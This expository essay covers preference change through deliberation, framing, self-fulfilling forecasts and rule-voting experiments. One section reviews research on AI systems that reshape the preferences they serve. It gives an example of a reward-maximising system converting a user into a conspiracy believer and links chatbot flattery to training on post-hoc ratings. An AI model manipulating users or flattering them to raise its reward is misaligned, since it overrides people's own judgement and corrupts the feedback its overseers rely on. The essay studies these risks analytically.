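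List thinks the independence requirement is probably too strict, because people might well change their minds about flats and schools after hearing what their neighbours think of parks. But once opinions about one pair of options can depend on opinions about a third option, people can gain by misstating their views during the discussion as well as in the vote.

### Who draws the line

The town can escape its voting cycle if the residents agree on how to order the options along a line, but several orders are possible. If they talk mainly about money, they'll put flats first because flats earn the town the most, then the school, which pays some rent, then the park, which earns nothing. If they talk mainly about children, they'll put the school first, then the park, then flats. In each case, one group's ranking does not fit the line. Suppose that its members adjust by swapping their two lower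 choices.

| Residents | Before discussion | Line x-y-z (money) | Line y-z-x (children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 flats voters | x>y>z | x>y>z | x>z>y |
| 33 school voters | y>z>x | y>z>x | y>z>x |
| 33 park voters | z>x>y | z>y>x | z>x>y |
| Plan that beats both rivals | none | school (y) | park (z) |

No first choice has changed, and each winning plan beats both rivals by 66 to 33. A third line, based on traffic, could put the park at the quiet end, flats in the middle and the school at the busy end, and then flats would win. The plan in the middle always wins, so whoever sets the frame picks the winner. They can do this without lying, since money, children and traffic all matter.

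After the discussion about money, the park voters get the school, which they used to rank last and now rank second. Their new rankings would be the same whether they learned that the park would cost more than they thought or went along with a chairman who only wanted to talk about rent.

Framing can do harm even though circles are rare, because it can replace a clear winner as well as break a deadlock. Suppose 40 residents rank the plans flats > school > park, 35 rank them park > flats > school and 24 rank them school > flats > park. Flats win, beating the school by 75 to 24 and the park by 64 to 35. If a discussion about money leads the 35 park voters to rank the school above flats, the school wins instead, beating flats by 59 to 40 and the park by 64 to 35.

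These examples assume that everybody accepts the frame. In a real meeting, somebody can object that money isn't the point, and the town may end up with two competing lines and no agreement. This protects people from the person setting the frame, but it also removes the consistency that meta-agreement was supposed to provide.

### Simulated discussions

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, tested the optimistic view with computer simulations. Members of a group announce their rankings one at a time, and after each announcement every listener may move towards the speaker. A later paper by the same team, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy's *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, explains the rule. The listener adopts the ranking r that minimises

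w × d(speaker's ranking, r)² + (1 − w) × d(listener's own ranking, r)²

Here d is the distance between two rankings, for instance the number of pairs of options they order differently, and w is the weight the listener gives the speaker. If w is a half, the listener moves to a ranking halfway between her own and the speaker's, and if w is zero, she keeps her own.

In the 2021 simulations, discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, a looser form of single-peakedness that lets people be indifferent between their top options. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences. Both results held whether or not the group reached a meta-agreement. Discussion can therefore bring a group closer to single-plateaued preferences simply because people move towards one another, even without a shared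 understanding of the issue.

The later paper found that it also matters who speaks first. The team simulated groups of 3 to 99 people choosing among three options, starting from random rankings. In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, about 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for members who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were 35–37% and about 8%. Carrying the most weight was a big advantage in groups of three, but that advantage was half as large in groups of seven and disappeared in somewhat larger groups. Groups in which the first speaker had more influence also tended to move closer to single-plateaued preferences, so some of that shift may come from people moving toward an early opinion.

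Real people do not start with random rankings, and some move away from a speaker they distrust, which the model rules out, so the percentages are not estimates for real meetings. But the order of speaking affects the result even though the simulated listeners have none of the usual mental biases, so training people to be more reasonable would not necessarily remove the effect.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, reproduced some of the 2021 results and objected that the simulated members never discuss what the options are like. In his own model, people exchange views on policies and on where each candidate stands, which can reduce circles and bring preferences closer to a line. He fitted a simpler version, without the views about candidates, to data from America in One Room, a large deliberative poll. A rule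 based on what he calls ego explained the recorded changes better than the assumption that people trust the best-informed speakers. He concludes that being well informed does not necessarily make someone persuasive.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

People can also be influenced by forecasts of how others will vote. Suppose that 20% of voters always support a policy, 30% always oppose it, and 50% follow whichever side the published forecast expects to win. If the forecast puts support at 20%, the followers oppose the policy and support is 20%. If it puts support at 70%, the followers back the policy and support is 70%. A forecaster could therefore decide the outcome by choosing which figure to publish, and the forecast would be correct either way, so accuracy cannot show that a predictor is neutral.

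Economists first worried about the opposite problem, that publishing a forecast could make it wrong. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that traffic forecasts can fail in this way, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

In 1954, Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a forecast can take account of its own effect on the outcome and still be accurate, provided that the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

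If the 50% now side with the expected loser and all switch at once when the forecast passes 50%, no forecast comes true, because a low forecast produces 70% support and a high one produces 20%. If they switch gradually instead, so that support falls steadily from 70% when the forecast is zero to 20% when it is 100%, a forecast of about 46.7% comes true. Some forecast must come true whenever the graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve, because the curve has to cross the diagonal on which the two are equal.

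Computer scientists now call the subject performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as the search for methods that produce models that work well on the data those models bring about. The central idea is a map from each possible predictor to the data that would result from using it. A predictor is stable if no other predictor would do better on the data that results from using the first. It is optimal if no other predictor would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. In the bandwagon example, both forecasts get the vote share exactly right, so neither standard favors one over the other.

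Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that smoothness is unnecessary if the forecaster may randomise, and that a computer can find suitable forecasts efficiently. Such forecasts can still be uninformative. In the underdog case with sudden switching, a forecaster could repeatedly publish a figure just below 50% six times out of ten and just above 50% four times out of ten. Support would be 70% after the lower figure and 20% after the higher one, so it would average 50%, matching the forecasts, although no single vote would be near 50%. Perdomo also proved that a predictor can pass a very wide range of accuracy tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so someone looking at the data might conclude that the predictor had no influence.

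To find out whether a forecaster affects a vote, researchers need to know what would have happened without the forecaster. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention, like giving a drug. A researcher could compare districts that receive different forecasts, or none. The bandwagon example does not specify what the followers would do if nobody published a forecast, and some real voters may have no settled view until they hear one.

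Forecasters may also want to change the outcome. Doctors predict illness partly to prevent it, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes that aim from accuracy. An official who predicts support for a policy may have both aims, and neither a record of correct predictions nor a test of the forecasting model on past data would show which one shaped the figures. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that a fixed test, unlike people, does not react to the system being tested.

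### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Forecasts influence people through a single published number. An AI system that deals with someone for months can influence her in many more ways, and developers usually train such systems as if her preferences stayed the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect rewards, and let the rewards change. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

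- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, which include anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set A of actions open to the AI;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function for each cognitive state θ, which scores what happens as a person in that state would score it.

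The AI's action can therefore change the person judging it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. The total becomes positive with the third theory, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has enough time. Once converted, Bob wants the system always to show him conspiracy theories, although he previously wanted it never to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no way of behaving is best by the standards of every version of the person that could arise.

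They compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and each has a flaw:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Over a long period it can pay to change her |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Almost any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her early views |
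| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on her allowed | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the future ignored | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
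| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. They liken the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them, to final reward, and this similarity may help explain why chatbots flatter. Initial reward can also go wrong, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

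The model can show what an objective would lead an AI to do, but someone still has to answer the main moral question of which version of the person has authority. Carroll and colleagues stress that the mathematics may not settle this even in principle, because the same influence can look desirable if they keep the numbers in Bob's case but change the story. Their definition of influence also needs a baseline for how the person would have changed if the AI had done nothing, which they admit can be hard to establish in practice.

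They suggest that the model could also describe a society whose collective preferences change. In the town, an AI that chose the topic of discussion and judged itself by the residents' final rankings could pick either winner, because the frames of money and children would give it the same score. Either way, 33 people would get their first choice and 66 their second. By their original rankings, 33 would have got their last choice, and which 33 would depend on the frame.

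Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that preferences range from passing wants to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people construct them partly through interaction, including with AI. Their model tracks the state of the world and a person's preferences and beliefs. It separates the AI's actions from the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set this structure, so the model can represent their choices as well as the AI's.

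They ask the system to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits that they call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence: the system should keep conflict between her layers of preference, such as her cravings and her values, below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
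- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that feed her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, so designers should regulate it. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI may have shaped the person doing the endorsing. The limit on influence is meant partly to contain this problem. But somebody has to set that limit, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance between preferences, how much regret or change to tolerate, and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor. They also accept that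 measuring change against no intervention is a poor guide where existing preferences rest on discrimination or addiction.

Their limits apply to one person at a time, and they acknowledge that effects among many users do not reduce to effects on individuals. In the town, choosing a topic of discussion decided what was built, because it led a third of the residents to swap their two lower choices. A limit on influence over each person might easily permit that swap.

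## Experiments in which citizens deliberate

In the formal models, the modeller decides how people respond to one another. To learn what real people do, researchers have to bring them together, let them talk, and ask their opinions before and after. Much of the evidence comes from the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin devised and first ran in Britain in 1994.

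### How a deliberative poll works

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public about an issue.
2. They invite the people they interviewed to a weekend of discussion, and usually pay those who come.
3. They send out a briefing that sets out the main arguments for and against each option.
4. At the event, participants discuss the options in small groups, to which the researchers assign them at random. Trained moderators keep the talk civil and try to stop anyone from dominating it, without giving their own views.
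5. The groups prepare questions and put them to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
6. Participants privately answer the original questionnaire again. Nobody asks them to vote as a group or to reach agreement.

Opinions may change between the two questionnaires because of the weekend, or because of a news story that the whole country heard. Some polls had no control group to rule out the news as the cause. In others, researchers re-interviewed people who had declined the invitation, or interviewed a fresh random sample at about the time the weekend ended. Neither comparison is perfect, because people who attend a weekend of policy discussion may differ from people who don't. America in One Room, a large American poll in 2019, had a separate control group from the same survey panel. In Tanzania, researchers decided at random whom to invite, which makes the comparison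 cleaner.

### Nine polls on thirteen issues

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used nine deliberative polls to test the prediction that discussion brings people's rankings closer to fitting along a single line. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls. The others concerned the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut. The nine polls covered thirteen issues.

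On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that beat every other in head-to-head votes changed over the weekend. In one Texas poll, the number of people whose first choice was wind or solar plants fell from 103 to 65, while the number who chose energy conservation rose from 25 to 115. A government that knew these people's opinions perfectly before the weekend would have built the plants, but by the end of the weekend most of them would have preferred something else.

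List and colleagues also measured proximity to single-peakedness, the largest share of a group whose rankings all fit one ordering of the options along a line. It rose by 0.101 on average, by 0.134 on the ten issues of low or moderate prominence, and not at all on the three prominent ones (the monarchy, the Australian republic and New Haven's airport).

| Prominence of the issue | Number of issues | Average change | Change among those who knew more at the end | Change among those who knew less |
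|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The last two columns leave out three low-prominence issues, because those questionnaires had too few factual questions to measure knowledge.

Participants' first choices became slightly more varied while their rankings became more orderly, which is what Dryzek and List's idea of meta-agreement would lead one to expect. List and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants share a first choice. The index fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four issues.

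Participants' scores on factual questions also rose by about 22 points out of 100. List and colleagues doubt that participants were simply copying politicians they liked, because the preferences of the better-informed half moved closer to fitting along a single line than those of the rest did. This evidence is suggestive at best, since participants who were well informed by the end of the weekend may have been quicker or more interested from the start.

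In the same data, the line that best fitted the group's rankings changed on eight issues, and on six of those the winner changed too. People who learn how the options differ might well reorder them. But whoever frames a discussion can also pick the winner by supplying the line, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show which happened. Some of the changes may also be noise, because with a couple of hundred people and 24 possible rankings of four options, a few changed answers can make a different line fit best.

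### Separating discussion from briefing

By the end of a deliberative poll, participants have answered a survey, read a briefing and probably argued about the issues at home, and any of these might have changed their minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues isolated the effect of the weekend discussions in New Haven's March 2002 poll. They had interviewed 1,032 people from the city and surrounding towns, 133 of whom attended. Participants discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

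Half the groups discussed the airport first and tax sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire again after the first session. By then both halves had received the same interview and briefing, and had the same weeks to talk at home, but they had discussed different topics at the event.

Discussion made a large difference to views on tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue. In the first session, those who discussed tax sharing moved 0.313 towards sharing, while those who discussed the airport barely moved (−0.012). When the airport group later discussed tax sharing, it moved 0.318 towards sharing. Proximity to single-peakedness followed the same pattern, rising in the first session by 0.21 among those discussing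 tax sharing and by 0.07 among those discussing the airport.

Opinion on the airport moved much less, and in both halves. The half that discussed it first shifted by 0.168 and the other half by 0.085, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think most of this change came before the weekend, from the briefing and conversations with family and friends.

Their explanation is that people had already heard the arguments about the airport, so they had less left to learn from a weekend. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion in the previous year and had mentioned tax sharing seven times. The evidence from the other two prominent issues is mixed. In the British poll on the monarchy, the option with the most first choices had 136 before the weekend and 128 after it, but in the Australian poll one option's first choices tripled. The airport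 and tax sharing also differ in ways other than prominence. Each session in New Haven included a panel of experts as well as a group discussion, so the experiment shows only their combined effect.

The Tanzanian experiment separated information from discussion more directly. In 2010 the country discovered natural gas off its southern coast, in reserves later valued at about fifteen times its yearly economic output. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 adults across the country about what to do with the gas money. According to the International Growth Centre's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*, about 400 of them came to a two-day deliberative poll. Another group only watched a film about the gas, and a control group received no invitation.

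The film-watchers and the deliberators learned about the same amount, judging by a knowledge test, but only the deliberators' opinions changed measurably. They became more supportive of independent oversight of the gas money, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. They also turned sharply against paying the revenue directly to households in cash.

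Brennan proposes estimating what citizens would want if they all scored full marks on a test of political knowledge. In Tanzania, raising people's scores did not by itself change what they wanted. This result would count more strongly against his proposal if the film had lasted two days and viewers could have questioned a panel of experts. The deliberators may have learned things that the test did not cover, and nobody pressed the film-watchers to work through the arguments on their own. A person who did that conscientiously might change her mind as much as someone who deliberated in a group.

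The usual expert advice is to save a good part of a windfall like Tanzania's gas money. The Tanzanian participants began with a strong preference for spending it quickly, above all on health and education, and after two days of discussion that preference was at least as strong.

### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll of recent years dealt with issues on which many Americans already had fixed views. In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and 523 completed it. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report participants' ratings, from 0 to 10, of 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

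On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats started far apart, with many in each party at opposite ends of the scale. By the end, the average Republican and the average Democrat had moved closer on 22 of them. On 20, the parties had either drawn together significantly more than they did in the control group or ended on the same side. Some of the changes in support were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
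|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Both parties became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers. Democratic opposition grew from 58% to 75%, and the gap between the parties narrowed only because Republicans moved much further. Participants as a whole moved left in four of the five policy areas and right on the economy, where some Democrats worried about the national debt.

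Fishkin and colleagues also found that people who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Anyone at the end of a scale can move only inwards, so part of this would have happened without discussion, but the movement was significantly larger among participants than in the control group on every proposal. Among the 21 less divisive proposals, the parties drew significantly closer on only five.

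Participants also came to feel more warmly toward the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group barely changed.

### After ten months

The team surveyed both groups again in July 2020, shortly before that year's presidential election, and just after it. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) converts each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Their average on the economy rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then returned to 4.34. The small differences that remained appeared to vanish when participants were compared with the control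 group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

The researchers did not repeat the policy questions after July, so their findings on effects a year later concern voting and interest in politics. Just before the election, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. In the control group, Biden led by about 4 points. Participants were also following the campaign more closely than the control group, and more of them thought their own political opinions were worth listening to.

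The weekend probably doesn't explain most of that 24-point difference. The team had not randomly divided one set of volunteers into participants and controls, and the two groups differed from the start. The share of Republicans was about five percentage points lower among participants, more participants had degrees, and their policy views were already more liberal. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a statistical model that predicted votes from people's characteristics and opinions in 2019. It predicted most participants' votes well, but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderate or slightly liberal views. Discussion may explain the remaining difference, although the model could adjust only for recorded differences between the groups. The researchers estimated that opinion changes from the weekend added about two points to Biden's support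 a year later.

*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper urging developers to build AI that supports public discussion, cites the 2024 study as evidence that deliberation lowers hostility between parties "with persistent effects", but the ten-month survey suggests otherwise. The paper's complaint about cost is fairer, since the expense of facilitators, venues, careful sampling and payments limits even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred people. Moving online helps somewhat. NORC's *America in One Room* describes a 2021 sequel on climate and energy in which more than 900 Americans took part over the web. Software can now moderate such groups.

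Fishkin and colleagues expect participants to drift back towards their old views once they return to their usual friends and news. They argue that this does not matter if the purpose is to advise a government, because the poll records what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but the drift makes it even harder to decide whether a perfect predictor should predict what a citizen wants today or what she would want after a debate. The Republicans who came round to admitting more refugees in September had mostly moved back towards their old view by July, after months of bitter campaigning. The scores do not show whether they had forgotten good arguments or had since heard better ones.

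### When discussion drives people apart

Sunstein, who argued that laws help to shape preferences, has also described a "law of group polarisation". When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to move further in that direction, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and adjust their opinions to fit in with the people around them.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment they ran in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about sixty people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and divided them into ten small groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a decision on each. Members gave their own opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups generally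 became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

The Colorado study is consistent with the claim that taking part changes what people want, since discussion changed minds there too, but it counts against the expectation that discussion by itself moderates people. In Dallas, the groups were politically mixed, the briefing gave both sides, and nobody had to agree on anything. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result, and because the two events differed in all of them at once, comparing them cannot show which mattered most. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) come closer to an answer in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, a study of a large event on American fiscal policy where the organisers assigned people to tables at random. Participants'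 views did not shift as the law of group polarisation predicts, which suggests that who is in the group matters a good deal.

It may also matter who leads the discussion. Sandefur and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, where citizens met to discuss the country's oil revenue and group leaders largely determined the conclusions. In Tanzania, the researchers told facilitators to stay passive and assigned them to groups at random, which let them test for the same influence. Opinions did not move towards those of the facilitator, the men in the group or its initial majority. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but this is weaker evidence because people may not notice being steered.

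The briefing materials have had less scrutiny than the moderators. Organisers usually ask people with opposing views to check them for balance, but a balanced treatment of the listed options does not settle which options should be listed. In Tanzania a group of experts and political leaders helped to draw up the six policy questions before citizens discussed them. Researchers could test the effect of the briefings by giving different versions to different participants and comparing the results. Farrar and colleagues explain that organisers are reluctant to run experiments like this because a deliberative poll is also a public consultation, and participants who received the inferior version would give worse advice. As a result, nobody knows how much of the change in these polls came from the way the organisers set out the choice.

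### From the sample to the public

About 13% of the people interviewed in New Haven attended. They were somewhat better educated than those who did not, but similar in income, sex and race. Such similarities make a sample more credible as a picture of the public, but they do not show that the people who stayed away would have changed their minds in the same way. Someone who dislikes political discussion might hold her opinion more firmly afterwards, or keep quiet and leave with it unchanged.

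Most political talk also happens in conditions quite unlike those of a deliberative poll. *Deliberative Distortions?* places deliberation at the high end of a scale and the great majority of everyday discussions much nearer the bottom, because people seldom weigh the merits and have little knowledge to share. People also mostly talk politics with others who share their views, as the Colorado groups did.

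Citizens who deliberate can reach a very different view from the wider public, as Australia's vote on becoming a republic shows. Before a weekend of deliberation, 69 participants gave their first choice to the proposal on the ballot, a president appointed with parliament's approval, while 170 preferred a directly elected president. Afterwards, 209 put the ballot proposal first. In the national vote soon after, about 55% chose to keep the Queen.

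The 209 knew more and had heard the other side. Those are good reasons to take their opinion seriously, and Habermas and Cohen accept reasons of this kind because they concern how people reached a view. But they don't settle whether the 209 had a better opinion than the 55%, because questions about refugees or presidents have no agreed correct answer to check against. Two parties moving closer together isn't always an improvement either, because one of them may have been right. In Tanzania, where economists did have a view about the correct answer, deliberation brought citizens closer to it on borrowing and, if anything, further from it on saving.

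These polls can still influence people who did not take part. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017) found no change of opinion among people in the same communities who had not taken part or heard the arguments. But when members of Tanzania's elite saw the results from the few hundred participants before giving their own opinions on gas policy, they tended to side with the public on most major issues.

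## Experiments in which groups vote on their own rules

In some experiments, a group votes on a rule and then lives under it while researchers record how people behave. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, the government is free to ignore the opinions participants give. The experiments test an idea of the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought in the 1830s that a law has much more authority when the people have had a part in making it.

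Some evidence from ordinary life supports his view. Farmers in southern India break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But Dal Bó's *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions* points out that such patterns could have other explanations. Civic-minded people may both take part more and cheat less. Farmers may write better rules than officials would. A group that votes for a strict rule may consist mostly of people who would have obeyed it anyway.

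### A vote that may not count

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) designed an experiment to rule out these explanations. In 2006 they had 276 Brown University students play anonymously through computers in groups of four.

1. Each student plays ten rounds of a game, each time with a randomly chosen member of her group. Both players choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect.
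2. The students vote on whether to fine anyone who defects against a cooperator.
3. The computer decides at random whether to count a group's votes. If it counts them, the majority wins and the computer breaks any tie. If it ignores them, it introduces the fine or leaves the game alone, again at random.
4. The students learn whether the fine applies, and whether the vote or the computer decided. They do not learn how many people voted each way.
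5. They play ten more rounds.

The instructions to students used neutral words, with no mention of fines or cooperation. A student earned these points in each round, and 50 points were worth a dollar:

| What happens | Points without the fine | Points with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| She cooperates, her partner defects | 10 | 10 |
| She defects, her partner cooperates | 60 | 48 |
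| Both defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A student earns more points by defecting, whatever her partner does, but two defectors get 40 points each when they could have had 50 by cooperating. In the first round 32% of students cooperated, and by the tenth only 7% did. With the fine, a student whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too, earning 50 points instead of 48, but a student who cooperates with a defector still gets only 10. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only if she is at least about 94% sure that her partner will cooperate. A vote might increase cooperation by making people more confident that others will cooperate.

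In all, 53% voted for the fine. The next table gives the share of students who cooperated in the round straight after the vote.

| Rule and student's own vote | Group's vote decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Fine, voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| No fine, voted for it | 24% | 24% |
| No fine, voted against it | 15% | 4% |

The computer chose at random which groups' votes to count. Students who voted for the fine and got it by vote were therefore, on average, the same kind of people as those who voted for it and got it from the computer. They also faced the same payoffs, so the 24-point gap between them must come from how the fine came about. This assumes that students' votes were unrelated to those of the rest of their group, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that they were related.

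The vote had no immediate effect on students who had opposed the fine. They began to cooperate more two rounds later, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but the effect had faded by the seventh round. Among supporters, the effect lasted all ten rounds and ranged from 20 to 32 points.

### Selection and the democracy effect

The democracy effect is the change in behaviour caused by choosing a rule by vote, beyond the effects of the rule itself and of who voted for it. In the first round after the vote, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50% in groups that had it imposed. This gap exaggerates the democracy effect because of a selection effect, since the groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more cooperative to begin with.

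Researchers outside a laboratory can rarely hold a vote and then ignore it. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) worked out a correction that needs no votes from the people on whom the rule is imposed. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of a population would vote for a rule, and that in the groups where it passes, 80% of members voted for it. In those groups, supporters cooperate 70% of the time under the rule and opponents 40%. When the rule is imposed on other groups from the same population, people cooperate 50% of the time.

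| Measure | Calculation | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the rule, as observed | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% | 64% |
| The same behaviour, reweighted to the whole population | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% | 58% |
| Groups that had the rule imposed | observed | 50% |

The raw gap is 14 points. Six of them (64 − 58) are due to selection, because they disappear when supporters are weighted by their share of the population. The other eight (58 − 50) are the democracy effect.

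Dal Bó and colleagues applied this method to the data from Brown, including some later sessions. Cooperation was 70% where groups had chosen the fine and 48% where the computer had imposed it. Supporters made up 75% of the groups that chose the fine but 53% of all voters, and reweighting to correct for this lowers the 70% to 61%. That leaves a democracy effect of about 13 points of the 22-point gap.

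The 2010 paper gives a different breakdown because it starts from a larger gap, the 55-point difference between groups that voted for the fine and groups that voted against it. Selection accounts for 8% of that gap, the fine itself for 66% and the democracy effect for 26%. Most of the improvement would therefore have come from the fine even without a vote.

A further check used the 23 groups that had split two against two, where chance alone decided whether the fine was introduced. Over the remaining ten rounds, cooperation averaged 52% in groups where a tied vote had introduced the fine and 44% in groups where the computer had ignored the vote and imposed it. The difference is in the same direction as the earlier result, but with so few groups it could easily be due to chance.

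Reweighting also depends on people's votes being unrelated to those of the rest of their group. In simulations where group members resembled one another, the method found a nonexistent democracy effect about 15% of the time, instead of the 5% the test should allow. Neighbours and party members resemble one another, so the method is riskier with real electorates than with strangers in a laboratory.

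### Where choosing a rule makes a difference

Many other experiments use a public goods game, in which people decide how much of their money to keep and how much to put into a common pot that benefits everybody. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) let some groups vote on a fine for people who gave too little. When the fine was too small to make contributing profitable, groups that could vote on it contributed 47% of their money on average, including the groups that rejected it, while groups that had the same fine imposed on them contributed 33%. When the fine was large enough to make contributing profitable, groups contributed 96% if they had chosen it and 93% if it was imposed. Holding a vote may therefore do little to increase obedience to a law when the government can punish every breach, and more when the law depends on goodwill.

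Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher (2010) let group members pay to reward or punish one another. Rewards and punishments both raised contributions more in groups that had voted for them. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Tyran (2014) got a similar result with formal and informal punishments, and called the gain a "dividend of democracy". But in all three studies, the groups that chose a rule may have differed from those that did not, so selection may explain some of the gain.

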